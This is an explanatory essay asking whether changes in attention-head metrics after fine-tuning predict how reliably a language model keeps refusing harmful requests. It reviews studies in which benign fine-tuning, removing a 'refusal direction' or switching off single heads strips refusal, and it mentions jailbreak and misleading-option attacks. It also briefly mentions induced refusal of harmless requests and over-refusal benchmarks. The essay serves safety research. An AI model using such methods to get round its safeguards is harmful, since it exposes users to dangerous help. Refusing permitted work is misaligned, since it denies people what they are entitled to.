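# Do changes in attention structure after fine-tuning show changes in alignment robustness?

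## Attention heads, fine-tuning and the claim that links them to robustness

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Alignment training is fine-tuning that aims to make the model helpful and harmless, so that it follows instructions but refuses requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. Alignment robustness is how reliably the model keeps refusing such requests when a user rewords them, when an attacker tries to get around the refusal, or when someone fine-tunes the model again for another purpose.

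Nearly all language models in use are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Its characteristic part is the attention head, a small unit that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Even Llama 3 8B, a modest-sized model from Meta used in much of the research on refusal, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

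Fine-tuning changes how these heads behave, and some researchers read the changes as evidence that a model's alignment has become weaker or stronger. This approach is appealing because attention weights are easy to record, and researchers don't have to provoke the model into harmful answers and grade them. A single number might also reveal damage that a short test would miss. Judging whether any such number is reliable requires both experiments and an understanding of what a head computes.

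### What an attention head computes

At each layer the model keeps one vector for every token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: it begins as a numerical code for the token itself, and every layer adds its output to it. A head takes the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query of a token, together with the keys of that token and the ones before it, then fixes the attention weights:

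$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in the original transformer). The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes each token's weights sum to 1. This operation is called the softmax. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with long vectors the scores would grow large and nearly all the weight would go to one token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1. The sum stops at $i$ because a model that predicts the next token cannot use the tokens that follow. The weights, arranged with one row per token, form the head's attention pattern.

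The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights and multiplies the result by a fourth learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$. All heads in a layer do this side by side, so the layer changes the residual stream as follows, with $h$ running over the heads:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h} W_O^{h} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_j$$

Each term of the outer sum is the output of one head. After the heads, a feed-forward network (the MLP) processes each token separately and adds its output to the same stream.

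Vaswani and colleagues stack the heads' results and then multiply once, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to summing the heads' separate outputs. They prefer the sum because it makes it easier to see how a head works. Where a head reads from depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, what it copies depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the two operations are separable. If fine-tuning reversed the sign of one head's output projection, the head would subtract what it used to add, but its attention pattern on the same input would not change. Each head also contributes only one term to the sum, so other heads and later MLPs can cancel its contribution or make up for its loss.

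### Entropy, pattern distance and sink value

A structural metric is any number that one computes from a model's internals instead of from its answers. Attention entropy, for example, describes how widely a head spreads its weights. For one row of the pattern, with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$, it is

$$H = -\sum_{j} a_j \ln a_j$$

which is 0 when a single token receives everything and $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens receive the same. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, averaged this quantity for each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google. Some heads in the lower layers were so diffuse that they typically gave no single word more than a tenth of their attention.

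To compare two heads, one takes the weights $P$ and $Q$ that they give to the same tokens and measures how far each lies from the average of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical patterns and $\ln 2$, about 0.693, for patterns with no overlap. Some papers, including *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021), report its square root, called Jensen–Shannon distance, so figures from different papers are not always on the same scale.

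For example, suppose a token can read from four tokens. Head A gives them weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and head B gives each 0.25. The entropy of A is $-0.97 \ln 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01 = 0.030 + 0.138 = 0.168$, and the entropy of B is $\ln 4 = 1.386$. The distance between them uses the average of the two rows, which is 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13. Head A's term is $0.97 \ln(0.97/0.61) + 3 \times 0.01 \ln(0.01/0.13) = 0.373$, and head B's is $0.25 \ln(0.25/0.61) + 3 \times 0.25 \ln(0.25/0.13) = 0.267$. Half their sum is 0.320, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.566.

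Another head, C, has the weights 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01. Its entropy is 0.168, the same as A's, but its divergence from A is 0.623, which is almost twice the divergence between A and B and close to the maximum. Entropy therefore does not measure head diversity, which is how much a model's heads differ in what they attend to. One way to measure diversity is to average the distances over all pairs of heads.

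A low number is not in itself a defect. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer of BERT tend to behave alike. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers removed a substantial fraction of a trained model's heads with little effect on performance. In the paper's own simplified mathematical model, all heads first learn the same average signal and only later become different from one another.

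Sink value measures something else again. Many heads put a large share of their attention on one token, usually the first in the text, whatever that token happens to be. Researchers call it an attention sink. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, locate the sink as the token $k$ that receives the most attention from the other tokens over all heads together, and define the sink value of head $h$ as the average weight that the other tokens give to $k$ in that head:

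$$\alpha_h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_k|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} A^{h}_{ik}$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of all tokens except $k$. If every token's row gave the sink 0.97, as head A gives its favourite, the sink value would be 0.97.

The meaning of a high sink value is less clear. In the middle layers of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to a separator token that carries no content. Clark and colleagues noticed that a head which links direct objects to their verbs attends mostly to the separator when the current word is not a noun. They also calculated how strongly the model's predictions respond to each attention weight, and found very little response to weights on the separator from layer 5 onwards. They guess that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. BERT reads text in both directions and is not a chat model, so it is only a partial guide to current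 systems. But if sinks in chat models work similarly, a change in sink value may only mean that a head is idle more or less often.

### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts $x$ with desired answers $y$, such as refusals or maths solutions, and trains the model to imitate them. The training lowers the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer. In preference optimization, people or another model mark which of two answers is better, and the training makes the better kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a separate reward model, which learns to predict the preferences and then scores new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

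Either method can update every weight in the model or only a small addition to it. Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, are the usual form of small addition. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write it, a weight matrix $W$ stays frozen and the training learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ (the letter $A$ has nothing to do with the attention pattern):

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

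The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 32 reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 262,000. The position of an adapter determines how it can affect attention patterns. An adapter on $W_Q$ or $W_K$ changes a head's pattern directly. An adapter on the value, output or MLP matrices does not change the patterns in its own layer for the same input to that layer. It can change patterns only in later layers, by changing the residual stream they receive as input.

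A model can easily lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when it is fine-tuned on harmless data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests in their benchmark that received unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, it was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. The full fine-tuning, which made five passes over the data, also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%, but this was a much smaller effect than the loss of refusal. The loss was easy to reverse in models that had first been given extra safety training. After the same 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring their rate of unsafe answers back to zero.

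Researchers do know something of how refusal works inside a model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, ran chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_{\text{refusal}} = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

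This difference is the refusal direction. When the researchers removed the residual stream's component along it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests, such as one for a list of machine learning books. The result held in open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Despite its name, the direction may stand for "harm" or "danger". The researchers also did not know how a model computes it from the text.

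The research that identified the refusal direction began with a search for the individual heads and neurons behind refusal, which found the rough outlines of a circuit but gave little insight. The refusal direction still makes it possible to measure how much a head contributes to refusal, by projecting the head's output onto that direction. This calculation needs the value and output matrices, which entropy, pattern distance and sink value don't use.

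### From a moved metric to a prediction about refusals

The argument from attention to alignment robustness has the following form:

1. A structural metric moved between the model before fine-tuning and the model after it.
2. Therefore the mechanism behind refusal changed.
3. Therefore the model will refuse harmful requests more reliably, or less reliably, than before.

Published work usually makes this claim less explicitly. *Alignment Robustness Depends More on Training than Architecture* (2026), a survey of head diversity in released models, suggests it in its title, but its author describes the findings as "empirical patterns, not causal claims" in the forum post *How alignment affects attention specialization across model families*. Each part of the argument can fail while the others hold.

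A measure of attention structure can change simply because the prompts, random seed or numerical precision changed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports how much heads vary when the same architecture is trained several times from different random starts. Heads in the middle layers differed most between runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. This result is more relevant to comparisons between models from different companies, where some of the difference in head diversity may come from the random start alone. It is not quite the right baseline for comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned version starts from the original's weights.

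The inference from metric to mechanism is more doubtful, in my reading of the evidence the weakest of the lot.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. One head, which earlier work had described as measuring line width, also joined the two halves of year numbers and the pieces of long words. They conclude that what a head does on a narrow task rarely matches what it does in general. If so, a change in a head's attention pattern may relate to any of its functions, which may not include refusal.

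*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), by contrast, traces the damage from harmless fine-tuning to heads that carry information about both hallucination and refusal. Training on the new task weakens the heads' hallucination signal, and the refusal signal weakens with it. On this account, a change in the heads is a change in the mechanism behind refusal. But the change is in how strongly the heads are active, which an attention pattern does not show.

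Guo and colleagues place the damage in the last layer's MLP rather than in the attention heads. They measured how sharply the probability of a refusal reacts to small changes in the weights. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, this sharpness rose 11.2-fold in that MLP, compared with 1.2-fold for a control task of science questions. They also copied the residual stream after the last layer from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the original margin of refusal over compliance. This is weaker evidence, because the state after the last layer almost entirely determines the next token, so the test cannot separate a change in attention from a change in an MLP. If the sharpness result is right, refusal can collapse with little change in any attention head.

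An experiment on maths training comes close to showing that a model can become less safe with little change in its attention patterns. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies heads in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, that seem to support refusal. When the model answers without written reasoning, these heads shift their strongest attention to the empty space where the reasoning would have been. Fine-tuning on school maths problems raised the model's rate of harmful answers by 8.7 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which the most active of these heads made this shift fell by only 0.8%. The measure is coarse because it records only which token gets the most weight, so it misses any change that leaves the top token the same. A probe of the residual stream in the same region dropped by 44%, so the model had changed internally in ways that the heads'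 patterns barely reflected.

Even if the mechanism did change, it is still unclear how much the behaviour will change. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights drifted towards those of a deliberately harmful version. At first the weights drifted quickly, from 0 to 6.0 on their scale, while a safety score for the answers fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the drift slowed and the score fell below 1. The same amount of internal change can therefore have a small effect on safety at one stage and a large effect at another. Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal in their damaged model still rose through the layers, but the compliance signal rose higher. Someone who measured only the refusal signal would have found it fairly normal.

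### Five things called robustness

The claim is hard to assess partly because "robustness" covers at least five different properties, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

- *Refusing plain harmful requests.* The tester sends harmful requests in ordinary wording and counts the unsafe answers. The harmful score of Liu and colleagues is of this kind. So is the rate that Guo and colleagues report, although they call it an attack success rate: the attack in their case is the fine-tuning, and the requests carry no disguise.
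- *Resisting attack prompts.* The tester wraps the same requests in a role play, a false context or a string of characters chosen to defeat the refusal. Experiments that compare training methods by their attack success rates mostly concern this property.
- *Surviving further fine-tuning.* The tester measures refusal, trains the model on new data and measures again. The studies by Guo and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Yan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues all belong here, the last with harmful examples mixed into the data.
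- *Tolerating internal noise or ablation.* The researcher disturbs the attention weights or switches off whole heads. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* reports that the loss of a single head can make a model answer many more harmful queries, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) describes training that spreads safety over more heads, so that the model withstands such losses better.
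- *Keeping the metric itself stable.* The researcher asks whether head diversity, or some other structural metric, stays where it was. This is the main concern of *Alignment Robustness Depends More on Training than Architecture*, which tracks a diversity score called the Specialization Index and also tests sensitivity to attention noise. The work on heads across independent training runs belongs here too.

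A model can improve on one of these properties while getting worse on another. Guo and colleagues gave one copy of their Llama model extra safety training on 256 examples, after which it refused every harmful request in the benchmark, where the original had let 6.2% through. But the copy was less robust to further fine-tuning. After training on the 100 harmless examples, it answered 85.7% of the requests unsafely, compared with 75.4% for the original. The same reversal appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. Tolerance of ablation is even further removed from ordinary use, since a person who can only type prompts cannot switch off a head. It matters mainly for models whose weights are public.

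The stability of the metric has the weakest connection to refusal of all. A base model has had no alignment training, so that training cannot have reduced its head diversity, but nobody would rely on the model to refuse.

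## Surveys of released models before and after alignment training

Companies often release a language model in two versions, a base model and an instruction-tuned model that has also gone through alignment training. Anyone can download both, run the same text through them and compare their attention heads. This costs much less than training a model, so a single researcher can compare models from many companies, but can't control how those models were trained.

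### The Specialization Index survey

An independent researcher posted the survey *Alignment Robustness Depends More on Training than Architecture* to Zenodo, an open research repository, in January 2026. The survey covers more than 25 models from eight vendor families and compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The researcher ran all the models at the same numerical precision, verified the prompts with digital fingerprints, and repeated the measurements with three random seeds. These steps rule out some simple errors. But the weights of a released model are fixed, so the seeds can only show how repeatable the measurement is, not how different the attention heads would be if the company had trained the model again.

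The survey measures head diversity with the Specialization Index (SI). The description published with the preprint gives no formula for the index. The formula matters because entropy and pattern distance can give conflicting results for the same model.

After alignment training, SI was 56.3% lower in Meta's LLaMA-3.1 and 7.95% lower in its LLaMA-2, but 4.2% higher in Mistral. The author links Mistral's result to sliding window attention, in which each token can read only from a fixed number of the most recent tokens. The forum post *How alignment affects attention specialization across model families* reports that Google's Gemma-2, which also uses sliding windows, fits the same pattern. This explanation is incomplete because, when a test prompt is shorter than the window, the window excludes nothing and the model computes exactly what it would with full attention. Any effect on such a prompt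 would have to come from training on longer texts, or from something else that Mistral and Google did.

The Phi models, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text, had an SI of about 0.33 at every size, although the largest had 10.8 times as many parameters as the smallest. From these results the author ranks the influences on SI, strongest first, as training method, sliding windows, other features of the architecture, and size. The Phi result is reasonable evidence that size has little effect on SI within that family.

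In the preprint, robustness means either steady head diversity or tolerance of attention noise. Both concern the model's internals, and the published description mentions no test of refusals. The author presents the findings as patterns, not causes, and asks readers to suggest confounders and to judge whether SI is "a reasonable proxy for attention diversity at scale".

The forum post describes a test that adds noise and uses the model's response to sort low SI scores into "pathological" and "healthy" ones. This distinction is sensible, since heads might become alike because training damaged them or because the model needs fewer kinds of head. But the response to noise is another structural metric. To learn which low scores go with unsafe behaviour, someone would have to compare both metrics with the models' answers.

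### Grouped-query attention and the noise result

The survey's most striking number concerns two attention designs. In multi-head attention, the original design, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced, each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with the other heads in its group. This saves memory because a model has to store the keys and values of earlier tokens while generating text.

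*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives the formulas for both designs. In a layer with $H$ query heads and $G$ key-value heads, each group contains $r = H/G$ query heads. Counting from 0, query head $h$ computes attention by the usual formula, but with the keys and values of key-value head $g = \lfloor h/r \rfloor$, which is $h/r$ rounded down. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads in each layer, so query heads 0 to 6 all use key-value head 0. These seven heads can still have different attention patterns because their queries differ, but an error in the shared keys or values affects all of them.

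At matched model size, the survey found grouped-query attention about 5,800 times more sensitive to random attention noise than multi-head attention. Sharing keys and values across heads should increase sensitivity somewhat. If seven heads each receive an independent random error of the same size, the errors partly cancel, and their sum is typically $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, times as large as one error. If the heads share a single error and their outputs point the same way, the sum is seven times as large. Sharing would therefore multiply the sensitivity of one layer by $7/\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6. To reach 5,800, the difference would have to compound over many layers, or the multi-head model's sensitivity would have to be very small.

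The second possibility deserves attention because the 5,800 figure is a ratio of two averages. As a hypothetical example, if noise changed the multi-head model's score by 0.0001 and the grouped-query model's by 0.58, the ratio would be 5,800. If the multi-head model's score changed by 0.001 instead, which is still tiny, the ratio would be only 580. The absolute changes would be more informative than the ratio.

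The author also reports a permutation test with p < 0.05. Such a test shuffles the labels "grouped-query" and "multi-head" among the measurements and counts how often chance produces a difference at least as large. With three seeds for each design, there are only 20 ways to divide the six averages into two sets of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. To get below that, the test must have shuffled smaller units, such as prompts or layers. A test on such units can establish that two particular models differ, but establishing that grouped-query models in general differ from multi-head models would take many models of each kind.

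Grouped-query attention also looks robust or fragile depending on the test. The forum post reports that it was sensitive to random noise but held up better under "structured recursive alignment pressure". Qwen2, an earlier model from Alibaba, showed no degradation over the 50 generations of the survey's recursive test. So even two internal measures of robustness can rank the same designs in opposite orders.

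Venkatesh found better support for the idea that sharing makes a model fragile by switching off heads one at a time in three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, and three Qwen2.5 models. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who received something. Switching off a single head removed at least 80% of the performance in every Qwen2.5 model, while the same loss took two to five heads in the Pythia models. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, it took two to six heads in the Qwen2.5 models and 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models.

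The counts are not fully comparable, because switching off one shared key-value head in Qwen2.5 disrupts six or seven query heads at once. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh says that isolating the effect of sharing key-value heads would require matched models trained with and without it. None of the tasks involved refusals, so it is also unclear whether the pattern extends to safety-relevant behaviour.

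Researchers can make such a matched pair with fairly little compute. *GQA* describes how to convert a trained multi-head model to grouped-query attention by averaging its key and value matrices and then continuing pre-training for a small fraction of the original steps. A researcher could give the unconverted model the same extra pre-training, put both models through identical alignment training, and compare their refusals as well as their attention heads. This would remove differences between vendors from the comparison.

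### How the same families respond to harmful requests

If SI tracked something fundamental about alignment, other measures of attention might be expected to change in the same families. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the share of heads with an attention sink on the first token, meaning an average weight $\alpha^{l,h}$ above 0.3 on it:

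$$\text{Sink} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left[\alpha^{l,h} > 0.3\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Mistral-7B changed the most, from 97.49% of heads in the base model to 88.34% in the chat model. LLaMA3-8B went from 99.02% to 98.85%, a change of fewer than two heads out of 1,024. This is nearly the reverse of the SI result, in which Mistral changed least and LLaMA-3.1 most.

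The two results are compatible, because they cover different models (LLaMA-3 and LLaMA-3.1) and a head can change a great deal without crossing the threshold of 0.3. But whether alignment changed a family's attention heads depends on the metric. The input also matters. When Gu and colleagues gave the Mistral base model random tokens instead of ordinary text, its score dropped to 75.21%, a bigger change than the one between the base and chat models. When they repeated a single token, the score was zero.

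Behavioural data have to come from separate benchmarks. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) reports how many harmful requests each model fulfils. *OR-Bench* (2024) mainly tests over-refusal but includes toxic prompts that models should refuse. The table lists their results next to the two structural metrics.

| Family | Change in SI | Heads with a sink, base to chat | Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | Toxic prompts answered (OR-Bench) |
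|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −7.95% | 92.47% to 92.88% (7B) | 13.86% (7B) | 0.4% (7B) |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | −56.3% (3.1) | 99.02% to 98.85% (3, 8B) | no figure | 9.0% (3.1, 8B) |
| Mistral | +4.2% | 97.49% to 88.34% (7B) | 90.23% (7B v0.1), 67.05% (7B v0.2) | 20.3% (Small) |

Among these models, keeping more head diversity does not consistently go with greater safety. Mistral kept the most but refuses the least on both benchmarks. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) also found Mistral-v0.3 among the three most vulnerable of 13 open model families in various attacks on 32 models. A large loss of diversity doesn't consistently indicate thorough alignment training either, since Llama 3.1 lost more than Llama 2 but refuses less on OR-Bench.

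This mismatch is only weak evidence against SI. Three families can be ranked for safety in six ways, and four of those match neither the SI ranking nor its reverse, so a mismatch is likely by chance. The survey and the benchmarks may also have used different model versions. Still, using SI as a safety measure requires evidence in its favour, and these families don't provide any.

### Why differences between vendors are hard to attribute

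The claim in the preprint's title, that training matters more than architecture, is hard to establish from released models because vendors change many things at once. Llama 3.1 differs from Llama 2 in its pre-training data, tokenizer and alignment training, and it uses grouped-query attention, whereas the smaller Llama 2 models use multi-head attention. Any of these differences could explain the gap between −7.95% and −56.3%. The steady SI of the Phi models could be due to synthetic data or to anything else Microsoft does the same way at every size.

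*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which compares base and instruction-tuned models on forecasting, points out that even the step from a base model to its own instruction-tuned version combines instruction tuning, RLHF, safety filtering and training on answer formats. Meta does not release the intermediate checkpoints, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these changed the model. A fall in SI might come entirely from learning the chat format.

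Prompt format may also account for part of the difference in attention between a base model and its chat version. *Is Capability a Liability?* notes that base models don't reliably follow the special formatting that separates a user's turn from the model's. Including this formatting therefore gives the base model input it handles badly, but leaving it out tests the chat model on text unlike what it normally receives.

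Behavioural surveys have the same problem. Li and colleagues found that the safest models in their study shared an architecture, but did not attribute the models' safety to it because the vendors' safety data and training methods are not comparable.

Comparing models from different vendors can be misleading. Suppose three companies each release three aligned models, and a researcher measures how much head diversity each model lost and how often it gives harmful answers.

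| Invented family | Fall in head diversity | Rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, 10%, 15% | 12%, 9%, 6% |
| B | 25%, 30%, 35% | 32%, 29%, 26% |
| C | 45%, 50%, 55% | 52%, 49%, 46% |

The correlation between lost head diversity and harmful answers is +0.92 across all nine models but −1 within each family, where the models that lost more diversity are safer. This could happen if company C did little refusal training and also used a method that makes heads more alike. A developer at company B who trusted the overall correlation would treat lost diversity as a warning sign and try to preserve head diversity. If the correlation within the family is causal, that would make the model less safe.

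Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Adding more model families does not necessarily remove it, because each new vendor uses its own combination of data, architecture and training. Comparing several aligned versions of the same base model, with one thing changed at a time, would help.

A real correlation changed sign in a similar way in an earlier project by the SI survey's author. The project used embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents pieces of text, to measure how uniformly a model groups statements that mean the same thing but frame it differently. In Gemma, the correlation between this metric and the model's outputs was about 0.95, which would normally count as excellent. But nearly all of it came from a single category of purely numerical statements, and without that category the correlation was about −0.61.

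The Llama model in the same project failed in another way. Its embeddings barely differed between the framings, but the probabilities it gave to the statements varied strongly and systematically with the framing. Someone who looked only at the embeddings would have called the model neutral. The author tentatively suggests that alignment training may change a model's outputs without changing its embeddings. SI measures attention heads rather than embeddings, so it might do better. But it needs the same kind of check against output probabilities, without which the earlier metric would have looked very convincing.

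### One base model with two kinds of preference training

In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid the differences between vendors by starting from one model, Qwen3-8B. They study whether a model can resist a misleading option in a multiple-choice test. They add a fifth option to the four ordinary answers, containing an instruction such as a warning that any other choice will score zero. An attack succeeds when the model gives a wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly.

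They trained one copy of the model with DPO and another with PPO, a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF. The attack succeeded 18.3% of the time on the original model, 15.4% after DPO and 14.3% after PPO. For every attention head, the researchers also measured the attention norm on the added option at the last token before the answer. This norm measures how much the head's output draws on that option. They then subtracted the average norm for the ordinary options. In the original model, the difference was strongly positive for many heads in the deeper layers, meaning their output drew more on the added option than on the average ordinary option.

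Both DPO and PPO reduced that preference. DPO concentrated what remained in fewer heads, while PPO lowered it more evenly across the deep layers. Attention to the ordinary options also shifted. Attention and behaviour at least changed in the same models, and the direction makes sense, because a head that attends less to the misleading option should contribute less to choosing it.

PPO also did better than DPO on two further datasets. In one of them, which tests the choice of software tools, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after PPO and 8.7% after DPO. But with only one trained model per method, these results can't establish that an even change is safer than a concentrated one. The methods also differed in more than their objective. The DPO copy learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers through rank-64 adapters, and the PPO copy learned from another model's scores through rank-16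 adapters. Liou and colleagues did not alter the heads directly to see whether the answers changed, so the maps don't show that attention caused the improvement.

The results also don't show how a model handles harmful requests. Qwen3Guard has the same architecture as the ordinary Qwen3-8B, but Alibaba trained it further for safety. In the same test, the misleading options worked on Qwen3Guard 34.1% of the time, almost twice as often as on Qwen3-8B.

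## What a summary of attention can and cannot reveal, in theory

Even in a well-controlled survey, an attention score summarizes only one part of the model's computation and leaves out some information that matters for refusal. Several of these omissions follow from the definition of an attention head, so no experiment is needed to establish them.

### From a head's output to a single score

An attention score uses a head's weights but not the values that the head copies.

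Suppose two models each have one head that affects refusal. In both models, the last token of the prompt places 0.8 of its attention in that head on the same harmful word and 0.2 on words that have no effect on refusal. Per unit of attention, what the head copies from the harmful word changes the push towards refusal by +1 in model A and −1 in model B. The head therefore contributes $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = +0.8$ to refusal in A and $-0.8$ in B. Any score computed from the attention patterns alone is the same for both models, even though the head has opposite effects on refusal.

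Suppose fine-tuning reduces the attention on the harmful word from 0.8 to 0.4 in both models. In A, the contribution falls from +0.8 to +0.4, which makes refusal less likely. In B, it rises from −0.8 to −0.4, which makes refusal more likely. Without the values, we can't tell even whether the change in attention makes refusal more or less likely.

Averaging over heads loses more information. If one of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B went from an entropy of 0 to 1.386, the largest possible change over four tokens, the model's average entropy would rise by only 0.0014. A shift of 0.05 in every head would move the average 37 times as much, even if none of those shifts affected refusal. An average also ignores which head has which pattern. If two heads in a layer swapped patterns but kept their own value and output matrices, the average entropy and the average distance between heads would stay the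 same. The layer's output could still be very different, because each head would now copy information from the tokens the other head used to attend to.

Attention scores also do not measure what the MLPs compute. The last MLP runs after all the attention heads have processed the prompt, so fine-tuning that altered only that MLP would leave every attention pattern on the prompt unchanged. It could still make the answer begin with compliance instead of a refusal. The patterns would differ only once the model began processing its new answer, and that difference would be a result of the lost refusal.

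This possibility is realistic because Guo and colleagues found the sharpest safety-specific change in the last MLP. They also found that a fixed refusal-style prefix cut the damaged model's rate of unsafe answers by up to 50% without retraining. A prefix adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must have retained much of what it needed to refuse. But their fine-tuning updated all the weights, so it may have changed the attention heads too.

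### Different scores pick out different heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how much the choice of score matters when looking for heads that contribute almost nothing. They used 12 scores on 14 models from three families. Some scores used only attention weights, such as the average weight on the first token. Others used the length of the value vectors or of the head's output before the output projection. Six of the 12 scores measured a head on its own, and the other six were versions of these that compared the head with the rest of its layer.

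In Llama-3.1-8B, they set each score's threshold to flag about 10% of the heads, or roughly 102 of 1,024. They measured the overlap between two sets of flagged heads as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The highest overlap for any pair of scores was 0.58, or about 75 shared heads. The first-token score agreed much less with the others. For every other score except its layer-adjusted version, fewer than 19% of the flagged heads were also flagged by the first-token score.

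The researchers then switched off the flagged heads and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. While staying within 1% of the original accuracy, they could switch off an average of 4.6% of a model's heads using the first-token score and 12.2% using the best of the other scores for each model. The average length of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models. This makes sense because a head that spreads its attention over several tokens still contributes almost nothing if their values are all close to zero. Accuracy after removal is an imperfect test of inactivity, because other heads can compensate for a missing one, but it compares the scores by their effect on outputs.

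Whether fine-tuning makes more heads inactive also depends on the score. The table gives the share of heads the researchers could remove from each base model and its instruction-tuned version.

| Model | First-token attention, base to tuned | Best other score, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34% to 6.87% | 8.05% to 13.04% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% to 1.01% | 17.11% to 10.97% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.42% to 1.46% | 8.34% to 19.54% |
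| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% to 1.13% | 7.54% to 5.76% |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the two columns move in opposite directions. The percentages are coarse, because the researchers tried only seven thresholds per score and chose the best score separately for each model. Still, if someone reported only one column, their conclusion about what fine-tuning does would depend on which one they chose.

First-token attention also depends heavily on the text. To flag 15% of the heads in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model, the first-token attention threshold had to be 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The thresholds for the output-length score were much closer, at 0.457 and 0.435. A change in first-token attention after fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret unless both models read the same text.

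Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also compared the distribution of each score before and after fine-tuning, and found almost no change. This held for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF in the OLMo-2 models, and for the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. These included Llama-3.1-8B, although the Specialization Index survey reported a large fall in head diversity for LLaMA-3.1. The results may be compatible, because none of the 12 scores measures head diversity. A distribution also doesn't show which head has which score, so heads could swap roles without changing it. Still, the finding suggests that alignment training can change a model's behaviour greatly while leaving many summaries of its attention almost unchanged.

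### Spectral measures and the direction of information flow
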